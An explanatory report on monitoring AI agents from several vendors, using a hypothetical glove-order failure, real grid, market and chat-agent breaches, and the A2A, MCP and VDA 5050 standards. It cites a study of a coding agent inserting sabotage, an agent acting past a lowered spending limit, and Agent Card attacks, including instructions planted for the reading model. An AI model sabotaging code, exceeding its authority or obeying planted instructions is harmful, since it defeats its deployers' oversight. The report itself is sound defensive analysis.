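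If those alarms go to a person, they join the same queue as everything else, and the person may ignore the correct ones. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers, 94% of whom failed to notice that a coding agent had inserted sabotage. Even when a monitor warned them explicitly, 56% accepted the malicious code.

An assistant also needs access to the traces of both agents in a delegation. Anthropic's classifier checks a task when one agent hands it to another, because in the second agent's log the first agent's instruction looks like a request from the user. An assistant that could read only vendor B's traces could not check whether the distributor had authorised a request from vendor A's agent.

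### Whether human review should give way

Jeremiah Bohr argues that it is a category error to apply tools centred on human control to coordination among many agents. Bohr would instead oversee the interactions directly by logging them, monitoring coordination live, building in points where someone can intervene and limiting what the agents may do.

The agents' speed supports this position, since they arranged the glove purchase in about two minutes. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that emergency stops and rollbacks may be useless against irreversible actions, and that constant supervision removes much of the benefit of an autonomous agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's conclusion that human monitoring is inadequate on its own, and proposes legal infrastructure to supplement it.

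But the same paper also notes that AI monitors face the same risks as the agents they watch, and that finding a problem does not prevent it. A monitor built on the purchasing agent's language model might read "Wednesday" the same way. Software's large advantage in Anthropic's study also came from obviously dangerous commands, while the classifier often failed when judging what the user had agreed to. Automating the review would not settle who is to blame for a shortage either.

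Defenders of human review can also blame the conditions people work in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that keeping a human in the loop is meaningful only if that person can independently see what is happening in it. The distributor's supervisor does not meet this requirement because they cannot see the supplier's original message. Better information may still not be enough, since ParallelPilot's developers had a clearer view but did not feel more in control.

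The two positions are closer than they sound, because people still have to set Bohr's limits and decide when to intervene. The practical question is which decisions to leave to them. Claude Code's users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People are evidently reading the plans, though plans may also contain more to disagree with. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a similar pattern in an Anthropic study, in which experienced users approved fewer steps individually but interrupted more often.

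For the distributor, this suggests that software should check quantities and the carrier's arrival dates on every order and hold any purchase that would arrive too late. The supervisor would set the limits on what agents may promise, handle the orders that fail the check and approve commitments that the company cannot cancel.

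## Three failures in which no operator could see the whole system

Real operators have faced the same problem as the distributor's hypothetical supervisor. In 2003 a power company failed to notice that its grid was collapsing, although its neighbours' computers held accurate data about it. In 2010 US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and regulators needed nearly five months to explain why. In 2025 thieves used the credentials of one vendor's chat agent to copy data from hundreds of other companies. No language model made a bad decision in any of these cases, so they are evidence about what happens when information is split between organisations, not about how AI agents behave.

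### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Shortly after 4 p.m. on August 14, 2003, a power failure spread across parts of the United States and Canada that were home to about 50 million people. Some parts of the US had no power for four days. The times and figures below come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, Ohio. The Midwest ISO (MISO) was its reliability coordinator, so it watched FirstEnergy and other companies for trouble that could spread. American Electric Power (AEP) ran a neighbouring grid, and PJM was AEP's reliability coordinator.

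FirstEnergy's operators relied on alarms to tell them when a line failed. Soon after 14:14 the alarm program stalled, and FirstEnergy had no second alarm to report this. Two servers then failed and automatically paged the IT staff, who restarted one by 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem. They did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working, and no operator told them the alarms had failed until 15:42. Meanwhile the rest of the software kept collecting accurate readings and sending them to MISO and AEP. FirstEnergy's operators could have found the line failures by going through their screens one at a time, but they took the absence of alarms to mean nothing was wrong.

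MISO had the data but could not analyse it. Its state estimator, a program that calculates conditions across a grid from a limited set of measurements, went wrong at about 12:15 because it treated a disconnected line as connected. An analyst switched off the program's five-minute timer, corrected the error, forgot to switch the timer back on and went to lunch. MISO discovered this at about 14:40, but the program failed again. A tree had put another line, in PJM's territory, out of service at 14:02, and MISO received no automatic updates about that line. The line's owner had not posted the failure in the industry's shared database. MISO phoned PJM at about 15:29 to check, and had a working analysis at 15:41.

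By then several control rooms had been phoning one another for over an hour:

| Time | Event | What the people involved understood |
|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP asks FirstEnergy about a brief failure on a line they share | FirstEnergy has no alarm and sees no problem |
| 15:05 | FirstEnergy's first major line fails after touching a tree | MISO receives the circuit-breaker data but does not recognise a line failure until that evening |
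| 15:19 | AEP calls again, with confirmation from the site | FirstEnergy still sees no problem, and AEP decides to treat some of its own readings as a "fluke" |
| 15:32 | A second major line fails | FirstEnergy does not notice |
| 15:35 | AEP asks PJM to arrange a 350-megawatt cut in power transfers | Neither knows about the second failure |
| 15:36 | MISO warns FirstEnergy what would happen if the second line failed | MISO does not know that it already has |
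| 15:41 | The line shared with AEP fails for good | AEP tells FirstEnergy four minutes later |
| 15:56 | PJM warns FirstEnergy that its Sammis-Star line is overloaded | FirstEnergy cannot confirm it |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis-Star fails | The failure starts to spread out of control |

The companies disagreed on how much power the Sammis-Star line could carry. FirstEnergy used an emergency limit of 1,310 megavolt-amperes, while MISO, PJM and AEP used 1,076. A load of 1,200 would have been acceptable to FirstEnergy but an emergency to the other three. The investigators could not establish when or why the ratings had diverged. Each company could read its own figure correctly and still misunderstand the others.

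The Task Force concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load, before 16:05:57 would have averted the blackout. FirstEnergy had the authority to do this but did not understand the danger. AEP and PJM understood more, but the cut in transfers they were arranging would have had little effect. MISO's formal authority was incomplete because FirstEnergy had not signed the relevant agreement, though the Task Force held that MISO should have issued instructions anyway. Once Sammis-Star failed, people could no longer stop the blackout from spreading. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units had shut down.

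The Task Force published an *Interim Report* (2003) after three months and its final report after nearly eight. NERC, the industry's reliability council, took until July 2004 to finish *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), with help from more than 100 additional volunteers. By the time of the Task Force's final report, the investigators' detailed simulation covered events only up to 16:10:40, and they warned that they might never be able to prove some of their explanations. NERC and several others asked for wider use of recorders with synchronised clocks, which would make the next reconstruction easier.

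The Task Force's first demand was for binding reliability rules with penalties, and Congress provided for them in 2005. Utilities also built wide-area monitoring. A phasor measurement unit records the voltage at one point on the grid many times a second, with a timestamp from GPS satellites. Operators can then compare distant places at the same instant. In particular, they compare phase angles, which show how far the alternating voltage at one place is ahead of the voltage at another. The power flowing between two points is approximately

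> P = (V₁ × V₂ / X) × sin δ

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages, X is the reactance (the opposition to alternating current) between the points, and δ is the difference in phase angle. If line failures double X, the same flow requires sin δ to double, so a difference of 15 degrees grows to about 31. Operators can see this strain building across several companies' territory before they know which line has failed. In 2004 utilities had tested such systems in some regions but did not use them widely. A federal grant programme that began in 2009 helped them install more than a thousand units.

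This equipment could have warned MISO while its state estimator was out of use, but FirstEnergy's operators might not have believed it, since they dismissed accurate warnings by phone.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered. Investigators traced the start to a large investor that was selling E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The investor planned to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion according to the SEC and CFTC staffs' *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the investor's program set its rate of sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

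That rule depended on a busy market having plenty of willing buyers. But high-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster. The SEC and CFTC staffs concluded that high volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb more sales.

About 250 firms traded E-minis between two and three o'clock, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. Each firm knew its own orders and each exchange knew those it had received, but nobody could follow every order across the futures and share markets. Supervision was also divided between two regulators, with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) overseeing futures and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) overseeing shares.

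Nobody had time to assemble the information during the crash, but the investor could have given its program a price limit beforehand. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds when prices were about to move too far, and E-mini prices then began to recover. The safeguard did not require information about who was selling or why.

Twelve days later, the two agencies published preliminary findings that already described a firm that had only sold E-minis between 2:32 and 2:51. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the final report 30 September, nearly five months after the crash. That report left out the activity of Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom US authorities charged in 2015 with manipulating the E-mini market on the day of the crash and other days by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in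 2016, though researchers disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Regulators responded with trading pauses for individual shares and a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail, which the SEC ordered in 2012 under Rule 613. Until then, regulators "lacked a consolidated view" of orders from start to finish, according to former SEC chair Gary Gensler in CFO Brew's *SEC approves new funding proposal for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2023). Brokers and exchanges now report each time they receive, change, cancel, route or execute an order.

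The trail links these reports through identifiers that both sides of a handover record. Suppose an investor's order passes through two brokers on its way to an exchange:

| Event | Who reports it | Identifiers in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Broker 1 receives the order | Broker 1 | Customer's account code and broker 1's order number |
| Broker 1 sends it to broker 2 | Broker 1 | Broker 1's order number and routing code R1 |
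| Broker 2 accepts it | Broker 2 | R1 and broker 2's order number |
| Broker 2 sends it to the exchange | Broker 2 | Broker 2's order number and routing code R2 |
| The exchange accepts and executes it | Exchange | R2 and the exchange's order number |

A central computer matches the sender's report of R1 with the recipient's, does the same for R2, and checks that the date, the security and the names of sender and recipient also agree. It can then follow the order from the customer to the trade without relying on the clocks. If broker 1 reports sending R1 and nobody reports receiving it, the gap shows that somebody must correct a record.

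Clocks still matter for comparing the timing of orders that no message connects. A rule that the SEC proposed in November 2026 would require firms to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of a federal time standard. Two of these clocks could differ by up to 100 milliseconds, long enough for automated traders to exchange many orders.

The trail can help reconstruct a crash but not stop one in progress, because firms report by the following morning and regulators receive corrected data several trading days later. It covers shares and options but not futures. An SEC analyst could now trace the share orders of 6 May 2010 much faster, but would still have to look elsewhere for the sales of E-mini futures that set them off.

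The annual cost of running the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) rose from an estimated $55.8 million to more than $248 million, according to Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life*. The industry has fought over who should pay. In 2023 the SEC approved a plan that put most of the cost on brokers, but a federal appeals court threw out that decision in 2025. SIFMA, which represents brokers, argues in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that the SEC should pay through its own budget, and blames the present governance for the overruns.

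The other dispute is about privacy. Linking orders to customers helps investigators find one person trading through several brokers, but it also creates a large store of information about ordinary investors. In 2026 the SEC's inspector general investigated a leak of the agency's case files, and the American Securities Association cited the leak as a reason to remove investors' identifiers from the trail (Randall, 2026, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls*). Trade groups also want the SEC to destroy personal data it has already collected, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release Elicits Strong Industry Support*.

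The SEC began a full review in April 2026 and asked, among other things, whether to abolish the trail. In November it proposed to keep the trail but repeal Rule 613. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the SEC would take over the system from 29 exchanges and associations, and Congress would fund it. Firms would report much the same data as they do now. The SEC is taking comments until 25 January 2027, more than sixteen years after the crash.

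### The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer visitors and find potential customers. Its vendor, Salesloft, let companies connect it to other software, including their Salesforce customer databases. Drift made these connections with OAuth tokens, credentials that let one program use another without a password. Anyone who steals such a token can generally do whatever the program was allowed to do.

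Salesloft confirmed that intruders had accessed its development platform between March and June 2025 and stolen tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the thieves used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce customers. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the thieves counted the records in a database, exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and keys to other services. Google, where these researchers work, knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). The stolen tokens gave the thieves access without their having to trick Drift's language model.

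Salesloft knew which customers had connected Drift to which products. Salesforce had logs of what the thieves requested from its databases, and Google could see access to the email accounts it hosted. Only the customers could work out which secrets their staff had typed into support cases. Larsen and colleagues told customers to ask Salesforce for the exact queries the thieves had run, so a victim might need another company's help to learn what the thieves had taken from its own database.

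Salesloft could have replaced the tokens before 8 August if it had known about the theft. After that, each customer's system showed an approved application reading data it had permission to read. But some requests came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and some carried the label "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", clues that a single customer could easily overlook. Salesforce was probably in the best position to notice them, because it hosted many victims' databases and could compare requests across them.

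The known scope grew as investigators in different companies examined their own parts of the system:

| Date in 2025 | What became known or what companies did |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke the tokens that connect Drift to Salesforce |
| 26 August | Google publishes its findings; Salesloft's assessment is that customers without a Salesforce connection are unaffected |
| 28 August | Google confirms that the thieves also had tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read a very small number of accounts |
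| Early September | Salesloft reports that the intrusion into its development platform began in March |

A company that used Drift only for email could have believed for several days that it was safe, until Google advised all Drift customers on 28 August to treat every token connected to the product as compromised.

The response was also divided among companies. Google revoked the email tokens and disabled its connection to Drift, Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace, and customers had to replace their other exposed credentials. Shorter-lived tokens might have limited the theft. But the steps taken did not let anyone see what a connected agent does across several companies' systems.

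### What carries over to AI agents

| | Blackout | Flash Crash | Drift thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best placed to notice | AEP and MISO | Nobody in time | Probably Salesforce |
| Able to stop it | FirstEnergy | The exchange's automatic pause | Salesloft, Salesforce and Google, each for some tokens |
| Time available | 1 hour 52 minutes from the alarm failure | Minutes | At least ten days |
| First public findings | 3 months | 12 days | 8 days after the main thefts |
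| Fuller account | Nearly 8 months | Nearly 5 months | About 3 weeks after the main thefts |

In all three cases, important information lay just outside what somebody was monitoring. A line in PJM's territory disabled MISO's analysis. Salesloft first looked only at connections to Salesforce, and the audit trail leaves out the market where the crash began. Organisations tend to monitor what they own or regulate, but faults spread along the connections between systems. The distributor should therefore decide what to monitor by following an order through the supplier and the carrier to the clinic, even though it owns only part of that route.

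A supervisor watching four vendors' consoles could easily repeat FirstEnergy's mistakes. A console that shows no alarms may have stopped receiving data, so each one should display the time of its last update and raise an alarm when updates stop. Supervisors also need a rule for conflicting reports. If the supplier phones to say that a delivery will be late, the supervisor should check with the carrier even if the purchasing agent's console looks normal.

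The audit trail's routing codes would also work for agents. They link two companies' records of the same order even if the companies keep different kinds of records, but they don't show whether both companies understood the order the same way. This is less of a problem for securities firms because they report a short list of standard events.

The way the trail came about would be harder to copy. The SEC could require every broker and exchange to report, but the project still took years and ran far over its estimated cost. No regulator has similar authority over all the companies in the glove order.

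Grid operators can also use physics to check their data. The power flowing into any point on a grid must equal the power flowing out, so a state estimator can detect a wrong reading or line status. There is no equivalent law for checking what agents mean by a word such as "Wednesday". Goods and money do have to balance, however, so software could find the glove shortfall by comparing stock and the carrier's arrival dates with what the distributor has promised, without interpreting any agent's messages.

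The Drift thefts most resemble what a deployer of AI agents would face, because the companies had to piece the incident together from their own logs. But a few large platforms still held much of the evidence and could disconnect hundreds of customers at once. Agents that deal directly with one another may have no such platform between them.

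## What messaging standards let a monitor see

Agents that use the same message format can leave a readable record even without a large platform between them, because one monitoring program can read every vendor's messages. An interoperability standard is a published specification that lets different vendors' products exchange messages or data.

Two such standards could carry most of the messages in the glove order. Agents use Agent2Agent (A2A) to pass tasks to each other and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to use tools and data. Google launched A2A in April 2025. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026 and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and it now belongs to the same foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. MCP names its versions by date, and the latest is 2026-07-28, according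 to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026).

Suppose the distributor sends all its agents' messages through a gateway, a program that forwards traffic and can inspect it, and puts a monitor there. A2A requires encrypted connections in production, so a monitor elsewhere on the network could not read the messages.

### The glove purchase over A2A

A2A calls the agent that asks for work the client and the agent that does it the server. Here the distributor's purchasing agent is the client and the supplier's sales agent is the server. Under the rules in the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the purchase could go like this:

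| Step | What passes between the agents | What the monitor could record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent Card | The purchasing agent fetches a file that describes the sales agent, usually from a fixed address on the supplier's website | The sales agent's name, version, declared skills, web addresses and login requirements |
| 2. Request | A message asks for 250 cartons of gloves in time for Thursday | The full message, its identifier and the time it passed |
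| 3. Task | The sales agent opens a task and returns its number, with the status "submitted" and then "working" | The task number, the number of the wider conversation and each status sent |
| 4. Offer | The status changes to "input required", with the message "250 cartons, Wednesday. Confirm?" | The exact words of the offer |
| 5. Acceptance | The purchasing agent replies under the same task number | The reply and its time |
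| 6. Artifact | The sales agent sends the task's output, an order confirmation | The whole confirmation |
| 7. Completion | The status changes to "completed" | The final status and its time |

The supervisor could now read the supplier's reply as its system sent it, and not only as the purchasing agent filed it.

The monitor has to save these messages as they pass. A2A lets a client request a task's history later, but the server doesn't have to keep every message in it. The offer in step 4 is a status message, so the sales agent may discard it. An investigator who requests the history on Friday may then get only the confirmation. Under the specification, developers should not rely on messages to deliver critical information.

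The way the purchasing agent makes its request also affects how much information crosses the channel. By default the call stays open until the task ends or needs something from the client, so the "working" status in step 3 might never appear. To get each change as it happens, the client must open a stream of updates or give the server a web address to notify. The server may also answer a simple request with a single message instead of creating a task, which leaves no task number to look up afterwards.

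The "user" role in A2A could mislead a supervisor because it marks every message from the client, even when the client is another agent. In the glove order, the message accepting the Wednesday delivery has the role "user", although vendor B's software sent it.

### A stock check over MCP

Before any of this, the order agent looked up how many cartons the distributor had. Suppose the stock system offers a tool called "check_stock" through MCP. The order agent sends a request containing the method ("tools/call"), the tool's name and the item, and the stock system returns "350". The monitor can record both the request and the response.

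The sample request published with the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) repeats the method and the tool's name in its header, which a gateway can read without opening the body. The distributor could therefore let the order agent check stock but block it from calling a tool that changes prices.

The version described in the Model Context Protocol changelog (2026) removes sessions. In earlier versions, a client identified itself once, at the start of a session, and its later requests carried only a session number, so a monitor that missed the first exchange could not tell which program was calling. Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and the client should identify itself each time, though it does not have to. But the session number also grouped a client's calls, so the monitor now needs another identifier, such as a trace number, to tell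 which stock checks belonged to the clinics' order.

*The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* deprecates the Model Context Protocol's logging feature, so a deployer should not build new oversight on that feature.

The record shows the order agent's request and the stock system's reply, but not why the agent made the request or whether 350 cartons are really on the shelves. The client's name identifies the software, but not the customer or employee it is working for.

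The gateway also covers only the distributor's side. To make its offer, the sales agent presumably looked up the supplier's dispatch schedule, perhaps through MCP as well. That tool call would have shown that "Wednesday" was a dispatch date, but it took place inside the supplier's systems. As Ghumare points out, A2A does not describe what a vendor's agent calls within its own process.

### What a common format solves

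If ten agents all need to exchange messages and have no common standard, each pair needs its own adapter, for a total of 10 × 9 / 2 = 45. With a standard, each agent needs one implementation, for a total of ten. The monitor also has only one format to read.

The saving is smaller in practice because A2A messages can take three technical forms, and agents on version 0.3 are still in use alongside version 1.0. A task's status is written as "working" in version 0.3 and "TASK_STATE_WORKING" in version 1.0, so a monitor that searches for only one spelling will miss every task that uses the other. According to Ghumare, the project's JavaScript toolkit did not fully support version 1.0 until July 2026, four months after the specification froze.

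In principle, Agent Cards make it easier to find out which agents exist. Kin Lane, who built a directory of cards, reports in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (2026) that many are unreliable even as documents. There is also no standard registry. The A2A Project's *Agent discovery* suggests central catalogues but does not specify how agents should register with them. A supervisor who wants a list of every agent the distributor runs still needs someone to compile it.

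Shared task statuses probably help an overseer most. A2A has eight, plus a placeholder for "unknown". Version 1.0 also lets a client list its tasks on a server and filter them by status. A dashboard could query every A2A agent for tasks marked "input required" and put them at the top of the supervisor's screen. Developers interviewed by Long and colleagues tended to miss agents' requests for input.

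The "completed" status is less useful because the server assigns it to its own work. In the glove order, it arrives on Monday, when the sales agent confirms the booking. The clinics find out three days later that they are short of gloves.

A gateway also lets the distributor log and block messages in one place, if they go through it. *A2A protocol integration* describes a gateway that forwards every MCP call but, for A2A, gives one agent the address of another so that the two communicate directly. A distributor using this gateway would have a record of the stock check but not of the purchase.

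A gateway that forwards every message may still record less than an investigator wants. The A2A Project's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* advises developers to leave unnecessarily sensitive data out of messages, and the monitor can't record data they leave out.

### The supervisor's questions

The table assumes the distributor's gateway records every A2A and MCP message its agents send or receive, which is about the best these standards allow.

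| Question | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What did our purchasing agent ask for, and what did the supplier's agent reply? | Answered | The gateway has every message |
| Is the sales agent waiting for something from us? | Answered | The task's status shows it |
| What stock figure did the order agent receive? | Answered | It is in the MCP reply |
| Whose agent did we deal with? | Partly answered | The Agent Card gives a name and address, but somebody must check who controls them |
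| Has the supplier's agent changed since last week? | Partly answered | The card has a version number but no field for the underlying model |
| Did a person approve the purchase? | Partly answered | A task can pause for authorisation, but the log may not show who gave it |
| What was our agent's spending limit at that moment? | Unanswered | A2A messages have no standard field for it |
| Why did our agent accept Wednesday? | Unanswered | Its reasoning and memory stay with vendor B |
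| Does "Wednesday" mean dispatch or arrival? | Unanswered | Neither standard defines business terms |
| Did the sales agent hand part of the job to another agent? | Unanswered | A2A does not require it to report this |
| Has the supplier promised the same cartons to someone else? | Unanswered | A client can list only the tasks it has permission to see |
| Did anyone change the order by phone or email? | Unanswered | The change used neither standard |
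| Where are the cartons now? | Unanswered | Only the depot and the carrier know |

The Agent Card deserves some suspicion because the supplier writes it. The specification describes a skill as something the agent "is likely to succeed at", and the card has no field for test results. A supplier can sign its card, which lets a client detect tampering, but an intact card can still be wrong. Ghumare cites two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks has described. In one, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the web address, so that tasks go to the attacker. In the other, the card's descriptions contain instructions aimed at the language model that reads them.

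A2A defines "completed" precisely but accepts any structured data as the content of a message, so two companies can give a field such as "delivery_date" different meanings. The standard allows extensions, which are extra rules that an agent declares in its card and can require its clients to follow. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes one from Twilio, a communications company, that adds response times to the card. Medical suppliers could write one that defines "delivery_date", which would prevent the misunderstanding over Wednesday if both companies adopted it and their agents applied it correctly.

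Authority is harder to follow than meaning because it can pass through several agents. When an A2A server needs a credential or a person's approval, it can move the task to "authorisation required", which creates a visible point at which someone can consent. A client working for another agent can pause its own task and pass the request up the chain. The pause grants no permission by itself, and a credential given for one interruption does not automatically cover later messages.

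A mechanism for requesting authorisation works only if the agent recognises that it needs to ask. In Reid and colleagues' case, a buyer lowered a spending limit during a negotiation, but the agent acted as if it already had authority. Every message it sent could have followed the specification. A company could put the limit in a free-form field, but the other side would not have to check it.

### Warehouse robots and VDA 5050

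Physical automation has its own standards. One of them, VDA 5050, covers the distributor's warehouse. It specifies the messages between mobile robots and their fleet software, which it calls fleet control. The German industry associations for carmakers (VDA) and machinery makers (VDMA) publish the standard, and an institute at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) leads its development. The details here come from version 3.0.0, the VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026).

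At the distributor, vendor D supplies both the robots and the fleet software, so these messages may never leave vendor D's system. The standard matters more if the distributor buys robots from a second maker. Each robot then publishes its state to a message broker, and fleet control subscribes. If the distributor runs the broker, it can also subscribe its own monitor.

| What fleet control receives | What the standard does not require the maker to share |
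|---|---|
| The last waypoint the robot passed and those still ahead | How the robot works out where it is |
| The planned path, with estimated arrival times at nearby points | Why the robot chose that path |
| The status of each action, such as lifting a pallet | How the robot decides that an action has succeeded |
| The operating mode, which shows whether fleet control is in charge | What the person controlling the robot by hand intends to do |
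| Errors, each at one of four levels | The sensor readings behind the error |

As with A2A, fleet control receives identifiers, statuses and results, but the methods that produced them stay with the maker. Fleet control also withholds information from the robots. It may hold a rule that a certain type of robot must not use a certain aisle, but it leaves that aisle out of the route without sending the robot the rule. The specification also excludes traffic rules, safety requirements, cybersecurity and who is responsible for what.

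VDA 5050 covers only transport robots, and for them it defines the kinds of terms that A2A leaves open. "Automatic" always means that fleet control has full control of the robot, so a supervisor doesn't have to learn a different meaning for each manufacturer. A "critical" error means that the robot must stop driving but can take a new order, and a "fatal" error means that a person has to intervene. Such terms are easier to standardize for transport robots than for purchasing agents because a transport robot can do only a limited number of things.

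The standard also requires robots that choose their own routes to share their planned paths in every state message. A2A has no equivalent rule. Robots need one because they share a floor and can collide, but purchasing agents that draw on one supplier's stock can also interfere with one another. A similar rule might require each agent to announce how much it plans to buy, but not why. Competition law could be an obstacle, since the agents would be disclosing their employers' plans to rivals.

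Some of the monitoring is less reliable than it looks. Robots send state messages on a best-effort basis, so a message lost in the network is not resent. If a robot loses its connection, it keeps its order and drives on to the last waypoint that fleet control has released, while the supervisor sees only an old position. Robots can also send free-form information for debugging, but fleet control must not base decisions on it.

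### Earlier and competing standards

Attempts at a common language for agents predate A2A. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which companies and researchers founded in 1996, published one long before language models. A FIPA message had a type, such as "request", "propose" or "inform", and could name an ontology, the shared vocabulary that defined its terms. Two companies could have used an ontology to agree in advance on what "delivery date" meant. But someone had to write the ontology, and everyone had to use it in the same way.

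FIPA also tried to define each type of message by the sender's beliefs. An agent that sent "inform" was supposed to believe the content was true. In 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that nobody outside an agent could check this. He proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. If an agent committed to have 250 cartons at the buyer's dock by Wednesday, a monitor could check whether it kept that commitment without looking inside either agent.

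FIPA became a standards committee of the IEEE, an engineering association, in 2005, but FIPA's standards were used more in research than in business. A2A has much stronger commercial backing. The Agentic AI Foundation counts more than 150 partner organisations, some of them direct competitors, though an organisation can support a standard without using it regularly.

Standards for exchanging tasks partly consolidated when IBM merged its Agent Communication Protocol into A2A in August 2025, but standards for finding agents remain fragmented. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* lists A2A's cards alongside MCP's registry, AGNTCY, ANP, NLWeb and several others. A monitor that reads only one of these formats will miss agents listed only in another.

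### Whether agents should stay opaque

Opacity is a design principle of A2A, meaning that agents are meant to work together without sharing "their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". The case for this is partly commercial, because competing vendors would probably not join a standard that made them reveal how their products work. Agents outside the standard would use private formats, and the monitor would see even less.

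OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Notion take a similar position in Interoperable Context, a letter of December 2026. They commit to standards that let customers move instructions, documents and skills from one AI product to another. They make an exception for conversation histories, memories and "other internal states", which users and platforms may expect to stay private, and add that providers may need to protect proprietary information. The letter is about customers' freedom to switch products, not oversight, but the exception covers much of what the supervisor would need to find out why the purchasing agent accepted Wednesday.

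Obsidian, which makes a note-taking app, and other software makers answered with a letter of the same name, interoperable.md's *Interoperable Context* (2026). They argue that access which depends on a vendor's permission is not interoperability, and that people should keep their work in plain files that any program can open. The same applies to logs. If only vendor B's console can open the purchasing agent's records, the distributor loses them when it cancels the subscription.

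In *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (July 2026), engineers at the software company Earendil object that AI providers increasingly encrypt both an agent's reasoning, which the customer pays for, and its messages to sub-agents. A supplier's interest in protecting its secrets from a buyer does not justify this, because the provider is hiding the agent's work from the company that deployed it.

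That difference is the best reply to the commercial argument, because a vendor can keep its agent closed to other companies' agents and still open more of it to the deployer's overseer. A2A already lets a server publish a short card for everyone and a fuller one for clients that have logged in. A standard could similarly offer the overseer a fuller view of a task, including the agent's assumptions and the tool calls it made.

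VDA 5050 suggests that makers will accept some disclosure if customers want it. According to KIT, robot makers adopt the standard because it brings them more potential customers, and version 3.0 still obliges them to share planned paths. But a purchasing agent's plan may be worth a lot to a competitor, unlike a robot's path. The distributor can ask vendors A and B for a fuller view when it negotiates their contracts. It can reasonably ask the supplier for much less, perhaps only a carrier's arrival date on every confirmation.

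## Joining the vendors' records into one reliable trail

A gateway at the distributor records the messages its agents send and receive, but not what each agent did between messages, which is in the vendors' own logs. If the clinics demand compensation for Thursday's shortage, the distributor will want to combine the logs into one account that the supplier also has to accept. To serve as evidence, the records must link to one another, identify whoever acted and show any later changes.

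### Linking records with a shared identifier

Tracing tools link records by sending an identifier along with each request. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, puts the identifier in a header like this one:

> 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01

The opening "00" is the format version. The longest number identifies the whole trace and stays the same from the first request to the last. The next number identifies the step that sent the request, so each program replaces it with the number of its own current step before passing the header on. The final "01" means the sender may have kept a record.

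Each step's record, or span, contains the step's own number and the number of its parent, the step that led to it. The glove order could produce these spans, with short numbers in place of the real ones:

| Step | Whose software records it | Span | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the clinics' order | Vendor A | A1 | None |
| Check the stock | Vendor A | A2 | A1 |
| Buy 250 cartons | Vendor B | B1 | A1 |
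| Ask the supplier for an offer | Vendor B | B2 | B1 |
| Offer Wednesday | Vendor C | C1 | B2 |
| Accept and book the delivery | Vendor B | B3 | B1 |
| Clear a loading bay | Vendor D | D1 | B3 |

Software can build a tree from the last two columns even if the spans arrive out of order. A supervisor who doubts the bay booking can trace it from D1 back through B3 and B1 to the clinics' order without opening four consoles. The parent numbers also show that B1 started before D1, even if the vendors' clocks disagree. They don't show whether B2 came before B3, but vendor B recorded both with its own clock, so those two timestamps can be compared.

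In a tree, each span can have only one parent. If the purchasing agent combines two clinics' orders into one purchase, somebody must add a separate link from the purchase to the second order, or someone investigating that order will not find the purchase.

### What the spans contain

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for telemetry. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to the steps an agent takes, such as calling a language model, using a tool or invoking another agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specifies that the record of a step, called a span, can include the agent's identifier and version, the model requested and the model that generated the response. If vendor B filled in these fields, the distributor could see when the model behind its purchasing agent changed.

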